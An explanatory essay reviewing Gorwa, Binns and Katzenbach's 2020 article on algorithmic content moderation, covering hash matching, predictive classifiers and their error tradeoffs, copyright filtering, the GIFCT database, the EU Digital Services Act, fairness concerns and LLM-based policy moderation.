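# Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach on Algorithmic Content Moderation

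## What the article argues and who has used it

Content moderation is the work of deciding what users may post on an online service and enforcing those decisions. On early bulletin boards and forums, administrators from the community did this work. The largest services, such as Facebook and YouTube, now leave much of it to software that checks uploads and blocks some of them before anyone has seen them. In February 2020, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach published *Algorithmic content moderation* in the journal *Big Data & Society*. They explained how this software works and why they expected it to make several old problems with moderation worse. The article became one of the most cited works on its subject.

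### Why platforms automated

The article opens with the attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019. A terrorist strapped a camera to his chest, started a live stream on Facebook and entered the Al Noor Mosque with an assault rifle. The attacks killed more than 50 people. Only a few hundred Facebook users saw the video at first. Facebook took it down after the authorities reported it, but by then people had copied it to message boards. Within hours users were uploading it again to Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, sometimes with watermarks or other edits.

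Facebook later counted at least 1.5 million uploads of the video in the first 24 hours. Its systems blocked about 1.2 million of them, or 80%, before they went up. The company made digital fingerprints of about 800 versions of the video and compared every new upload with them. By Facebook's own figures, around 300,000 copies still got past the filter, but to find the copies by hand, reviewers would have had to look at every video uploaded. Gorwa and colleagues call the result an incredible technical feat and take it as evidence that platforms can no longer meet public expectations without automation. The case was also favourable to the technology, because the company knew exactly which footage it was looking for and few people thought the footage should stay up.

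Automated moderation is older than Facebook, and it has tended to arrive when a community outgrew its moderators. Users of USENET, a discussion network that predates the web, tried automatic filters as spam spread, and in 1993 one of them accidentally released a program called Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation. Wikipedia's volunteers later wrote bots to fight vandalism and enforce the site's rules. Commercial platforms faced the same problem at a much larger scale. They had already moved from community administrators to paid reviewers, many of them outsourced contractors in the Global South, whose taxing work and mental health had become a public issue.

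Governments also pressed platforms to act quickly. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, usually called NetzDG, gave platforms very little time to take down illegal posts. In 2016 Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft agreed with the European Commission on a code of conduct against illegal hate speech, which Gorwa and colleagues summarize as a commitment to remove hateful posts within 24 hours. The code also committed the companies to closer cooperation, which led to the industry body whose shared database of terrorist material Facebook used after Christchurch. Gorwa and colleagues argue that such short deadlines effectively force platforms to use software to find forbidden material. The argument depends on volume, since a few attentive people could meet a 24-hour deadline on a small forum, but it is hard to see how a service with billions of posts could meet one without software.

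Gorwa and colleagues accuse platforms of telling self-serving and unrealistic stories about their technical powers, but they don't dismiss the technology as hype. After a public controversy over Myanmar, Facebook improved the software that looks for hate speech in Burmese, and takedowns that began with an automated flag rose by 39% in six months. YouTube reported that machine learning had flagged 98% of the videos it removed for violent extremism, and Twitter reported that its internal tools had flagged 93% of the accounts it took down for terrorist propaganda. These percentages show that software was finding much of what the platforms removed by 2019, but they don't measure how many of the removals were correct or how much forbidden material stayed up.

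### The authors and "The Turn to AI"

The three authors came from different disciplines. Robert Gorwa was a political scientist working on his doctorate at the University of Oxford. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, was also research fellow in AI at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, from 2018 to 2020, according to the University of Oxford's *Reuben Binns* page. Christian Katzenbach was a communication scholar at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. The article reflects this mix. About half of it is a technical primer and a survey of systems in use, and the political argument draws on both.

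*Big Data & Society* published the article in a special theme of articles called "The Turn to AI". In the introduction to the theme, *AI will fix this*, published a year later, Katzenbach (2021) objects to the usual account of why automation spread, in which engineers make a series of breakthroughs and platforms adopt the results. He thinks the spread depended at least as much on two other changes. Companies, politicians and the public came to speak of platforms as responsible for what they carried, and governments moved towards stricter liability, which gave platforms a reason to screen all their users' posts automatically.

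The phrase in Katzenbach's title comes from Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to the US Congress. In a short essay in *Busted* that predates the special theme, Katzenbach (2019) reports that Zuckerberg used it and similar phrases more than a dozen times when members pressed him on misinformation, hate speech and privacy. Katzenbach treats this as a new case of the "technological fix", looking for a functional solution to a social or political problem. A filter might get better at spotting hate speech, he writes, but it can't strike a balance between free expression and harm that everyone accepts, because there is no single right answer for engineers to build in.

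Katzenbach's causes are hard to weigh against each other because machine learning improved, public expectations rose and legal pressure grew in the same few years, and Christchurch involved all three. His account does explain why an article with so much technical detail ends with questions about who decides. If platforms automated partly to satisfy governments and critics, the software's accuracy is only one of the things to examine.

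### What counts as algorithmic moderation

Gorwa and colleagues define algorithmic moderation narrowly, as systems that "classify user-generated content based on either matching or prediction", with the classification "leading to a decision and governance outcome". Their examples of outcomes are removal, geoblocking (hiding a post from users in a particular country) and account takedown. Matching means checking an upload against a collection of known items, and prediction means estimating whether something new belongs to a forbidden category. The definition would exclude a program that measured how angry a discussion had become if no decision followed.

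Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach contrast their definition with a much broader one from the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who in 2015 defined moderation as all the "governance mechanisms" that shape how people take part in a community, with the aim of helping them cooperate and preventing abuse. His definition covers deleting posts, but also social norms, the ranking of posts, and design decisions such as whether members can reply to one another. Gorwa and colleagues exclude norms, ranking and design as "soft" moderation and study only "hard" moderation, meaning systems that make decisions about content and accounts. They also limit themselves to the big commercial platforms, leaving out community-run moderation on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit.

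The line between hard and soft is less firm than this suggests. Half of the table of moderation systems on the next page is for soft consequences, such as flagging a post for review or showing it to fewer people. It includes Twitter's Quality Filter, which predicted whether a post was spam or low quality and made it less visible without deleting it. On the most charitable reading, the definition covers any system that reaches a decision about a particular post or account, however mild the result. That would include the Quality Filter but not norms or page design. This reading is harder to reconcile with the fact that "Algorithmic Content Moderation" excludes recommender systems by name, because a recommender that pushes down a particular post for breaking a rule does much the same thing as the filter.

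The narrow definition is practical because it picks out systems whose effects a user can point to, such as a missing video or a closed account, and might appeal or want explained. But it leaves out much of what platforms do to speech. For example, a post that stays up but is seen by almost nobody may not have gone through a moderation system under this definition.

Gorwa and colleagues worked from publicly available company press releases, white papers, technical reports and investigative journalism. They acknowledge that platforms are "cagey" about the details and that they have almost certainly missed some systems. They hope later researchers will use leaks and interviews with insiders to study single companies in depth. Many of the article's facts about how well the systems perform, including the Christchurch figures, come from the companies that run them, which matters for how one reads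 the article. The three political arguments are less affected because they rest mainly on reasoning about what automation does to an institution that was already secretive.

### The thesis

Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach mainly argue that the label "AI" covers systems that work very differently, and so affect users and policy differently, and that even "well optimized" systems could aggravate the problems platforms hope they will solve. They give three reasons. Automation could make moderation, already famously opaque, even harder to understand or audit. It could complicate existing questions of justice, meaning which groups, viewpoints and kinds of speech the rules favour. And it could obscure the political nature of decisions about speech, which they call depoliticisation. They present all three as risks and do not measure how often any of them has occurred. Nor do they call for an end to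 automation, which they think is here to stay. Their thesis is ambitious because it claims that some problems would remain even if the software made no mistakes, while critics of automated moderation usually complain about mistakes, which better engineering can reduce.

Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach draw their examples from copyright, terrorism and "toxic speech", a loose term that covers hate speech, harassment and personal abuse. Copyright enforcement relies mostly on matching, toxic speech moderation relies mostly on prediction, and counter-terrorism uses both.

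### Citations, teaching and law

Gorwa and colleagues' article was the most cited of 202 publications on content moderation analysed by Ozan and Sadıkzade in *Exploring Content Moderation Research*, a 2024 conference paper. The publications dated from 2016 to 2023 and came from the citation databases Web of Science and Scopus. The article had 185 citations. A 2018 study of how users make sense of having their posts removed or their accounts suspended was second with 139, although it had had two more years to be cited. *Big Data & Society*, which published the article, had the highest average of the ten leading journals in the sample, at 29.8 citations per article across nine articles. That average is mostly due to this one article, as the other eight average about 10 citations each.

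Exaly, a website that compiles citation data, later counted 271 citations for the article and ranked it tenth among everything the journal has published. The other nine are older, dating from 2014 to 2019. Exaly's figures are from about 2024, so the total at the end of 2026 is almost certainly higher.

The Exaly list also shows a weakness in Ozan and Sadıkzade's bibliometric ranking. "Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale", another article from the same journal and year, has 129 citations on the Exaly list but is missing from their top ten, where the last entries have only 46. They included only publications that had "content moderation" as an author keyword and met several other conditions, such as being in English, so their search probably missed some well-known work. Gorwa and colleagues would still rank first, as they are far ahead on both counts. Any citation total also combines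 different uses of the article, since some people will have cited it for its technical primer and others to build on or dispute its political arguments.

Teachers use the article as well. On H2O, a platform for free legal casebooks, *Governing Digital Technology* includes it as a 15-page reading, and it also appears in *Digital Platforms in the Age of Content Moderation*. Neither entry gives a university or an instructor, so the entries are evidence that somebody chose the article for a course, but they don't show how many students have read it. The Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit, lists the article in its online research library.

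There is little proof that the article influenced law. Citation counts and casebooks show only that academics read it. Its resemblance to the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 is weak evidence, because the transparency rules they share had already been proposed elsewhere. Gorwa and colleagues asked for minimum standards of transparency so that users and outside experts could understand how platforms make decisions about speech, and the Act imposed similar duties. But Gorwa and colleagues themselves cite an earlier source in support of their demand, the Santa Clara Principles, a 2018 statement on transparency and accountability in moderation. Showing that the article made a difference would require something like an impact assessment or a committee report that cites it for a specific provision.

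Personal connections don't settle the question either. Binns's job at the Information Commissioner's Office, a regulator, doesn't show that the office took up the article's conclusions. Gorwa has held a fellowship at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society organisation in Washington, according to Internet Policy Review's *Robert Gorwa* page, but the documented influence runs from the Center to the article. Gorwa and colleagues rely on a 2017 report by the Center for the warning that fully automated decisions are dangerous and for the worry that filters remove speech the rules allow.

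## Matching known content and predicting new violations

Matching and prediction make different mistakes, because only matching relies on somebody having already judged the item in question.

### How matching works

To block known material, a platform stores a hash of each forbidden picture, a short string of data computed from the file. Software can compare an upload's hash with the stored hashes faster than it could compare the pictures themselves, and companies can exchange hashes without exchanging the pictures. *Perceptual hashing technology*, a primer from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, treats hashing as an umbrella term for ways of making fingerprints of files.

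Cryptographic hashes, the most familiar kind, change completely when any part of a file changes. A software company can publish the hash of an installation file so that anyone who downloads the file can compute the hash again and check that nobody has tampered with it. This sensitivity makes cryptographic hashes a poor tool for moderation, because a user can change the colour of one pixel and get a picture that looks the same but has an entirely new hash. Adding a border or cropping the edge also changes the hash.

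Moderation systems mostly use perceptual hashes. These record features people would notice, such as the shapes in a picture or the frequencies in a recording, so a small edit changes only a small part of the hash.

Suppose a hash had only eight bits, and a forbidden picture had the hash 10110010. Someone adds a watermark, and the copy has the hash 10110110. The two hashes differ only in the sixth bit, so the distance between them is 1. An unrelated holiday photo has the hash 01100110, which is at a distance of 4 from the forbidden picture's hash. If the platform counts a distance of 2 or less as a match, it blocks the copy and lets the holiday photo through. With a threshold of 0 it would miss the copy, and with a threshold of 4 it would block the holiday photo too.

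PDQ, the photo-matching software that Facebook (now Meta) released in 2019, works the same way with 256 bits. It shrinks the picture, turns it grey and smooths it down to a grid of 64 by 64 points. It then uses a standard calculation called a discrete cosine transform to describe the grid as a sum of patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine. PDQ keeps 256 numbers for the broad patterns and writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for the others. Altering one pixel barely affects the broad patterns, so it changes few bits or none.

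PDQ's documentation counts two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in 31 bits or fewer, about 12% of the total. Two random hashes would differ in 128 bits on average, and almost always in more than 100, but real photographs aren't random, and the hashes of unrelated ones are sometimes much closer. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits an older program, pHash, as PDQ's inspiration. Facebook published PDQ together with a video-matching tool that its researchers had developed with academics from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia.

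This tolerance has drawbacks. A perceptual hash reveals something about the original picture, which a cryptographic hash should never do, and Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos has said he hates the use of the word "hash" for both. People can also engineer false matches between harmless pictures and forbidden ones. A heavily edited copy can still fall outside the threshold, which helps to explain why Facebook needed hashes of about 800 versions of the Christchurch video.

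### How prediction works

Matching can't find a threat that someone has just typed. The earliest filters for new text looked for words on a list. A crude one blocks "association" because of its first three letters and misses deliberately misspelled swear words. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a slur that is also a technical term in discussions of cars. In the 1990s researchers tried to improve on word lists by writing grammar rules to detect commands ("get lost!") and insults built on a pronoun ("you jerk"), and by counting polite words in the writer's favour.

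Modern classifiers learn from examples instead. People label many posts, for instance as "hate speech" or "not hate speech", following guidelines the platform has written. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The simplest models treat a sentence as a bag of words and ignore word order. Later ones use word embeddings, which give each word a position based on the words that usually appear around it, so that words with similar meanings sit close together. The finished model gives each new post a score, and the platform chooses the threshold for acting on it.

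A classifier of this kind learns only from the labels, not from the written rule. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify point out that annotators disagree with one another and that companies often find it impractical to relabel old examples when they revise their guidelines. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), a primer for the civil society organisation ECNL, Wisniak traces many inconsistencies in moderation to this extra labelling step between the policy and the model.

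In 2018 Google introduced a predictive classifier that could recognise child abuse images absent from any database. It later flagged photographs that two fathers had taken of their children for medical reasons, and Google closed both men's accounts. Matching would almost certainly not have flagged the photographs, because they were new, but it would also miss every new image of real abuse.

When violations are rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can wrongly flag many posts. Suppose 1% of a platform's 1,000,000 posts (10,000) break a rule, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the other 990,000. It makes 9,000 right flags and 9,900 wrong ones, so more than half of the posts it flags break no rule. The platform could set a stricter threshold, so that a post needs a higher score before the system acts. If the classifier then caught 60% of the violations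 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other posts, wrong flags would fall to 990, but missed violations would rise from 1,000 to 4,000.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Violations missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Permitted posts flagged | 9,900 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 48% | 86% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide. At the original threshold the classifier labels 98.9% of posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label 99% correctly. Engineers therefore usually report precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of violations caught). Precision also depends on how common violations are among the posts checked. If the platform checked only posts that users had reported, 10% might break the rule, and the original threshold would then give 90,000 right flags and 9,000 wrong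 ones.

Statistics alone can't determine which threshold the platform should choose. The stricter one spares 8,910 permitted posts but misses 3,000 more violations, so it is the better choice unless a missed violation is at least about three times as bad as a wrong flag. Most people would accept that ratio for credible threats of violence but not for mild insults. The choice also depends on what a flag does, since wrongly sending a post to a reviewer does much less harm than wrongly deleting it.

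According to Gorwa and colleagues, Facebook used a classifier to score posts for likely support of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Higher scores moved a post up the queue for specialist reviewers, and the company automatically removed posts with high enough scores. Facebook justified the automatic removals by saying that the classifier would be more accurate than its reviewers at this level. Gorwa and colleagues find this strange, because they would expect the company to measure the classifier's accuracy against the specialist reviewers' decisions. A model can be more accurate than individual reviewers, for example by averaging out their mistakes, but Facebook would need a better source of correct answers to know that its classifier was.

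### The typology and its hard cases

Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach combine the two methods with two kinds of consequence, and they give one example for each combination.

| | Match | Predict |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (blocking, removal) | PhotoDNA | Perspective |
| Soft (flagging, showing to fewer people) | YouTube's Content ID | Twitter's Quality Filter |

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid began developing PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash for images, in 2009, mainly to find known pictures of child abuse. Perspective, from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how toxic a comment is likely to be. Content ID finds copyrighted music and video on YouTube.

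The typology is useful because it breaks up the label "AI", but its rows are confusing because Gorwa and colleagues use "soft" in two senses. In their definition it means that a system makes no decision, while in the table it means that the decision is mild. Twitter's Quality Filter therefore counts as hard under the definition but appears in the table's bottom row as soft. Using two different words would have avoided the apparent contradiction.

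Perspective is harder to defend as an example of hard moderation. It only returns a score, and whoever runs the website decides what to do with it. Jigsaw itself suggested using it to give commenters feedback as they type or to help moderators do their job, and both uses belong in the bottom row. Content ID has the opposite problem, because copyright holders can choose to have a matching video taken down, which is hard moderation.

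Gorwa and colleagues partly concede the point in a note to another table, which says that many of these systems can be set to either kind of moderation and that they were sorted by "point of emphasis". It would be simpler to treat the rows as uses of a system and the columns as its technology. PhotoDNA could then appear in both rows, depending on whether a match blocks an upload or sends it to a reviewer. Two rows would still not cover every use. YouTube, for example, has used classifiers that detect swearing and harassment to stop videos from earning advertising money, which neither removes nor hides them.

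The distinction between the columns, matching and prediction, is clearer, though Gorwa and colleagues mention two cases that blur it. A matching system should probably treat several photos taken within milliseconds of each other as the same, even though they are technically different pictures. Face recognition software learns general patterns from many faces, which is prediction, and then uses them to check whether two pictures show the same person, which is matching. Gorwa and colleagues conclude that the distinction is a matter of degree in such cases.

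Matching decisions are still easier to question in practice. A matching system acts on an item because somebody put a particular picture, song or video on a list, and a critic can ask who listed it and why. A classifier's score comes from thousands of labels combined, so the critic has no single item to ask about. For the same reason, Gorwa and colleagues expect matching to produce fewer incorrect takedowns than prediction, with copyright as the main exception.

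### Correct matches that break no rule

YouTube began experimenting with automatic copyright checks in 2006 because it expected legal and commercial pressure. The media company Viacom sued it for massive infringement soon after Google bought it. The experiments grew into Content ID. Copyright holders upload their works, and YouTube fingerprints them and searches both existing videos and new uploads for matches. The fingerprints capture features such as the notes of a song, so Content ID can find a live performance as well as a copy of the recording. The copyright holder can then take the video down or collect a share of its advertising revenue.

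A match shows that a video on YouTube contains a protected work, but not whether the video infringes copyright. A critic might show a scene from a film to discuss it, and a comedian might borrow a tune for a parody. US law permits many such uses as fair use, and other countries have their own exceptions. The legal scholars Burk and Cohen argued in 2001 that software can't be programmed to weigh the context on which fair use depends. Gorwa and colleagues add that several empirical studies found substantial overblocking, the removal of lawful content.

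Better fingerprints don't solve this problem and could make it worse, because a system that recognises shorter and more distorted excerpts will also find more quotations and parodies. Users can challenge a decision, but Soha and McDowell, whom Gorwa and colleagues cite, found that winning even a clear case of fair use could take months, legal help and expert knowledge. If a user loses only the advertising revenue, the video stays online, but somebody else earns money from a lawful parody in the meantime. Matching works best when context matters little, as with known images of child abuse. These are illegal in almost any context, so a correct PhotoDNA match has nearly always found illegal content.

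European law has had to address the same gap. Article 17 of the EU Copyright Directive, adopted in 2019, makes large video and music sharing services liable for protected works that their users upload without permission. A service can avoid liability if it made its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that copyright holders had identified, and if it acted quickly on notices to take works down and keep them down. But Article 17 also forbids blocking lawful uploads and protects quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Users must be able to complain, and a human must review the decision.

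Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the parts of Article 17 that led to filtering. The Court refused in April 2022 (case C-401/19, Poland v Parliament and Council). It accepted that services would in practice need automatic filters and that these restrict freedom of expression, but it found the safeguards sufficient. It also held that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression, and that the law can't require a service to block material if the service would first have to make its own legal assessment of whether the material is unlawful.

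Gorwa and colleagues warned that the directive could entrench a system in which takedown is easier than careful investigation. The ruling supports what they said about the spread of filters, but it also gives users a legal objection to the overblocking they feared. Under the Court's reasoning, a match may be enough to block a complete film, but a match with a short clip in a review is not. The Court left open how a filter should recognise a parody, so much depends on how national laws and the services themselves distinguish parody from infringement.

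### Giving the written policy to a language model

Gorwa and colleagues wrote before platform moderators could paste a written policy and a post into a large language model's prompt and ask whether the post breaks the policy. Palla and colleagues call this "policy-as-prompt". Tools designed for it include Meta's Llama Guard, which takes a list of unsafe categories, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a developer's policy and returns a label with an explanation.

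The main attraction of LLMs is that a company can change its moderation policy quickly. To change a conventional classifier, it has to revise its guidelines, collect new labels and retrain the model, but to change an LLM's prompt it only has to edit text. Wisniak reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. She expects companies to add LLMs to cheaper systems, with simple filters handling spam and LLMs handling the difficult posts.

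One could see this as a third kind of moderation alongside matching and prediction. Keydar and colleagues come close to that view in their study of Facebook's hate speech policy. They start from legal theory's distinction between rules, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, and standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Word lists work like rules. Classifiers trained on labels are a hybrid, because people still set the categories and the examples. They argue that LLMs behave more like a judge applying a standard, since they take context into account and can recognise, for example, that members of a group have reclaimed a slur. Keydar and colleagues think this may even be something new, which they call "rules by the millions", meaning vast numbers of tiny rules, each fitted to a context, that no human wrote or could check.

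The example Keydar and colleagues give is weaker than their idea. They use a prompt from an online tutorial that tells the model to look for content "promoting violence, illegal activities, or hate speech" without defining hate speech. Any person or machine would have to use discretion to follow an instruction that vague. A better test would give an LLM a long and specific policy, like Facebook's, and measure how often it departed from the text. Keydar and colleagues do explain why companies shouldn't just train LLMs to follow rules literally, which is that doing so would take away much of the sensitivity to context that makes them worth using.

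Palla and colleagues tested how much the wording of a policy affects moderation decisions. They used 2,115 short texts, mostly playlist requests typed by users of a music service, which moderators had sorted into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to sort the same texts using differently worded versions of one policy. Versions with bullet points and sections did best, and long-winded versions did worst. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but led to different decisions on some texts.

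Two prompts that look equally good on average can treat individual users differently, and a company that checks only the average won't notice. The size of the effect is probably a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026. But stronger models can still have this problem, because any two imperfect systems can have the same error rate and make their errors on different posts.

Wording isn't the only influence on the result. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe a "prompt stack", in which instructions from the model's developer take priority over those of the companies and communities that use the model. A moderator's rule may look firm, but it is only one of several instructions, some of which the moderator may never see. Neumann and colleagues conclude that LLMs should only assist human moderators. Their argument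 is conceptual and doesn't include an experiment. It shows that a written policy can't guarantee the model's behaviour, though it can't guarantee a human moderator's either. Measurements are needed to establish how often a model departs from its policy and whether it does so more than people do.

On balance, an LLM that reads a policy is best classed as prediction. It has no database of known items and estimates whether a new post belongs to a forbidden category, which is how Gorwa and colleagues define the term. The same base-rate arithmetic applies. If the LLM wrongly flags 1% of permitted posts on a platform where violations are rare, many or most of its flags will be wrong. The difference is that the platform specifies what to look for with a written text instead of thousands of labels.

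A conventional classifier produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the platform acts. When an LLM outputs "violates" or "doesn't violate" instead of a score, there is still a tradeoff between missed violations and wrong flags, but it depends on the policy's wording and the model's training, and nobody may have chosen it deliberately. The explanation that comes with the answer doesn't necessarily help, because Keydar and colleagues warn that an LLM's stated reasoning gives only the impression of explaining its decision.

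## Opacity and unequal treatment

By 2020, years of pressure from researchers, journalists and activists had led Facebook to publish its detailed rules on speech, set up a formal appeals process and start work on an independent oversight body. Gorwa and colleagues feared that the rush to automate moderation would undo much of this progress. They also argued that even a perfectly accurate system would affect some groups more than others. It is hard to find out which groups a system treats worse without knowing how it works.

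### What users and researchers can't see

When a platform removes a user's video of a bombing and says it broke the rules on terrorism, the user may not know whether a person or software alone made the decision. If it was software, the user doesn't know whether the video matched a known item or a classifier gave it a high score, or what raised the score. Gorwa and colleagues write that companies keep such details vague on purpose, and that claims of intellectual property can help them deflect responsibility.

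If the video matched a known item, the user can't look up the entry. When Gorwa and colleagues wrote, the databases of forbidden material were closed even to trusted auditors and vetted researchers. The user also can't tell whether the mistake is rare. Gorwa and colleagues could not find out whether anyone audited the counter-terrorism systems, or what rate of false positives the companies considered acceptable. YouTube's automated systems mistakenly removed thousands of videos that activists and civil society groups had uploaded to document atrocities in the Syrian civil war.

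Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Spammers and terrorists would use published criteria to get around the filter, and nobody could publish a database of child abuse images. But these reasons don't justify keeping out vetted auditors, let alone hiding error rates.

Human moderation is opaque too, since a contractor who deletes a post rarely explains why. Classifiers make this worse, because they may apply no written criterion that anyone could disclose. But software is easier to examine than people in one respect, because a researcher with access can submit the same sentence a thousand times and change one word each time. Much of the opacity therefore comes from companies' refusal to give access, which a law can require them to provide.

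Gorwa and colleagues ask only for minimum standards of transparency, and they concede that transparency is no "panacea". Learning that a classifier deleted a video doesn't restore the video or make the rule behind the deletion a good one.

### The GIFCT database

Gorwa and colleagues' main example of secrecy is the hash database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft founded the forum in 2017, and its members use the database to share hashes of the terrorist pictures and videos they find.

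Facebook said in 2016 that "matching content will not be automatically removed". Its statements after the Christchurch attack showed that it had used the database to block hundreds of thousands of uploads automatically. Gorwa and colleagues suspected that companies blocked content automatically only for certain labels, such as a particular attack or group, but they couldn't confirm it. They also couldn't tell whether a company's own reviewers checked hashes that other members had added before the company acted on them.

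In its report on 2024, GIFCT (2025) says that adding a hash triggers no automatic action on another member's platform and that each member decides what to do about a match. This is a weaker assurance than Facebook's in 2016, because it would still be true if every member chose to block every match automatically.

GIFCT discloses much more than it did in 2020, when 13 companies used the database. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), it had 39 members at the end of 2025. Seven joined that year, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic, while X (formerly Twitter) left to focus on its internal safety work. The database held about 2.4 million hashes, and members added about 123,500 during the year.

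According to the report on 2024, the database then held about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 PDFs. About 91% of the hashes were labelled by type of behaviour. Of these, 76% were labelled as glorification of terrorist acts, 17% as graphic violence and only 2% as imminent and credible threats. The large share for glorification is a concern because matching can't distinguish propaganda from a news report or an archive of war crimes that uses the same clip.

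Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback. Nearly all of it was positive, which is mildly reassuring, though members may not have commented on a representative set. GIFCT gives no estimate of how many entries are wrong.

An outside auditor would also need the members' help, because GIFCT doesn't store the original pictures and videos, and reconstructing them from the hashes is extremely difficult. If the company that added an item has deleted its copy under its retention policy, it may no longer be possible to check the entry. GIFCT accepts that there is room for improvement. Researchers from START, a US-based consortium that studies terrorism, helped to write recommendations on transparency and accuracy for GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. GIFCT planned to carry them out during 2025.

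Accuracy matters more in a shared database than in a private one. In a 2019 paper, three civil society organisations, EFF, Syrian Archive and Witness, warned that wide use of a single database multiplies its errors. A similar problem arose inside Meta, whose Oversight Board (2024), a body of outside experts that reviews the company's decisions, has investigated several cases about automated enforcement. In one, decided in 2022, Meta had wrongly added a cartoon criticising the Colombian police to a matching database, and the system then removed the cartoon wherever people posted it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the database until the Board took up the case.

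### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users and researchers a right to some of the missing information. Article 17 requires a hosting service that restricts a post or account to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe any use of automation in the decision, including whether software found the content. The duty also applies when a platform demotes a post or cuts off its advertising income, so it covers many of the "soft" measures that Gorwa and colleagues' definition leaves out.

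Article 15 requires companies to publish regular reports on their automated moderation, including the purposes of their systems, the safeguards, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 20 requires online platforms to give users a free way to complain. Platforms can't decide these complaints by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Small companies are exempt from both sets of duties.

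These duties go a long way towards the minimum standards that Gorwa and colleagues wanted, but they have two weaknesses. Article 15 doesn't say how to calculate an error rate, so a company could count only the automated removals that it reversed on appeal, which would leave out mistaken removals that users didn't appeal. And an employee who supervises thousands of automated answers to complaints may not read many of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, asked in July 2026 for human moderators to decide appeals themselves.

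Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353.12 million records that the EU's eight largest social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. They compared the platforms' use of automation, speed and grounds for acting, and checked the records against the platforms' own transparency reports. A remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. They also found that the database's structure didn't fully suit what platforms needed to report. Reporting may have improved since then.

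Even if its records were perfectly consistent, the database would have a large gap because it doesn't contain the posts themselves. A researcher can see that a platform removed a post for hate speech and that software made the decision, but can't judge whether the post was hateful. The database also has no records of violations that the platform missed. It is therefore much more useful for finding out whether software took part in a decision than for measuring how often the software was wrong.

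### Why an accurate classifier can still be unfair

Gorwa and colleagues argue that any classifier of toxic speech has to favour one definition of offence over others, and that this choice will affect groups unequally. A classifier's accuracy is only how often it agrees with the chosen definition.

Suppose a platform bans all slurs, including one that members of a group have reclaimed and use among themselves as a friendly word. Even if the platform enforces the ban without error, it could remove 60 of every 1,000 posts by this group and 5 of every 1,000 by everyone else, so the group would lose posts at 12 times the rate of others.

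A different rule can close this gap, but better software can't. Suppose 55 of the group's 60 posts use the word in the friendly sense, and the platform decides to allow this use. The classifier now has to tell friendly uses from attacks, and it correctly identifies 45 of the 55. It removes the other 10 by mistake, along with the 5 attacks. The group now loses 15 posts per 1,000 instead of 60, but the system is less accurate, so a company that cared only about accuracy would have kept the old rule.

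Unequal removal isn't always unfair. If one group posts more threats, a ban on threats will remove more of its posts, and few people would object. The numbers 60 and 5 look unjust only because the friendly uses seem harmless, which is a judgement about the rule. The argument also applies to human moderators, who would remove the same posts if they were perfectly consistent. Automation matters because it applies the rule everywhere at once and leaves little room for a moderator to see that a case is harmless. Gorwa and colleagues similarly warn that automation could entrench unjust rules in a "rapid, global, and inscrutable fashion".

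The computer science field of "algorithmic fairness" studies such problems by comparing outcomes or error rates between groups. Binns had applied this approach to content moderation in 2017. But Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach doubt that it is the right frame, because it can miss injustice in the rules and in society. They give the example of a Facebook policy meant to treat all racial categories equally. It protected people from hate speech based on race or sex but not age, and a group defined by both a protected and an unprotected trait lost its protection. The policy therefore protected "white men" but not "black children". Checking whether the software made the same number of mistakes for each race could have missed this problem.

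The example shows that fairness measurements are insufficient, because they can't establish whether a rule is just. They are still useful for detecting when a classifier flags harmless posts in one dialect more often than in another. Gorwa and colleagues mention this kind of bias, which has turned out to be common.

### Perspective's record

Perspective, the comment-scoring tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is a good test of both arguments because outsiders could query it freely. Its first model was trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which crowd workers had labelled for personal attacks and harassment. Soon after the launch in 2017, people found that Perspective scored the single word "Arabs" as 63% toxic and "I love führer" as only 3% toxic. Jigsaw's own researchers found the same kind of problem in ordinary sentences, which are a more realistic test than single words.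 For example, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it named an identity.

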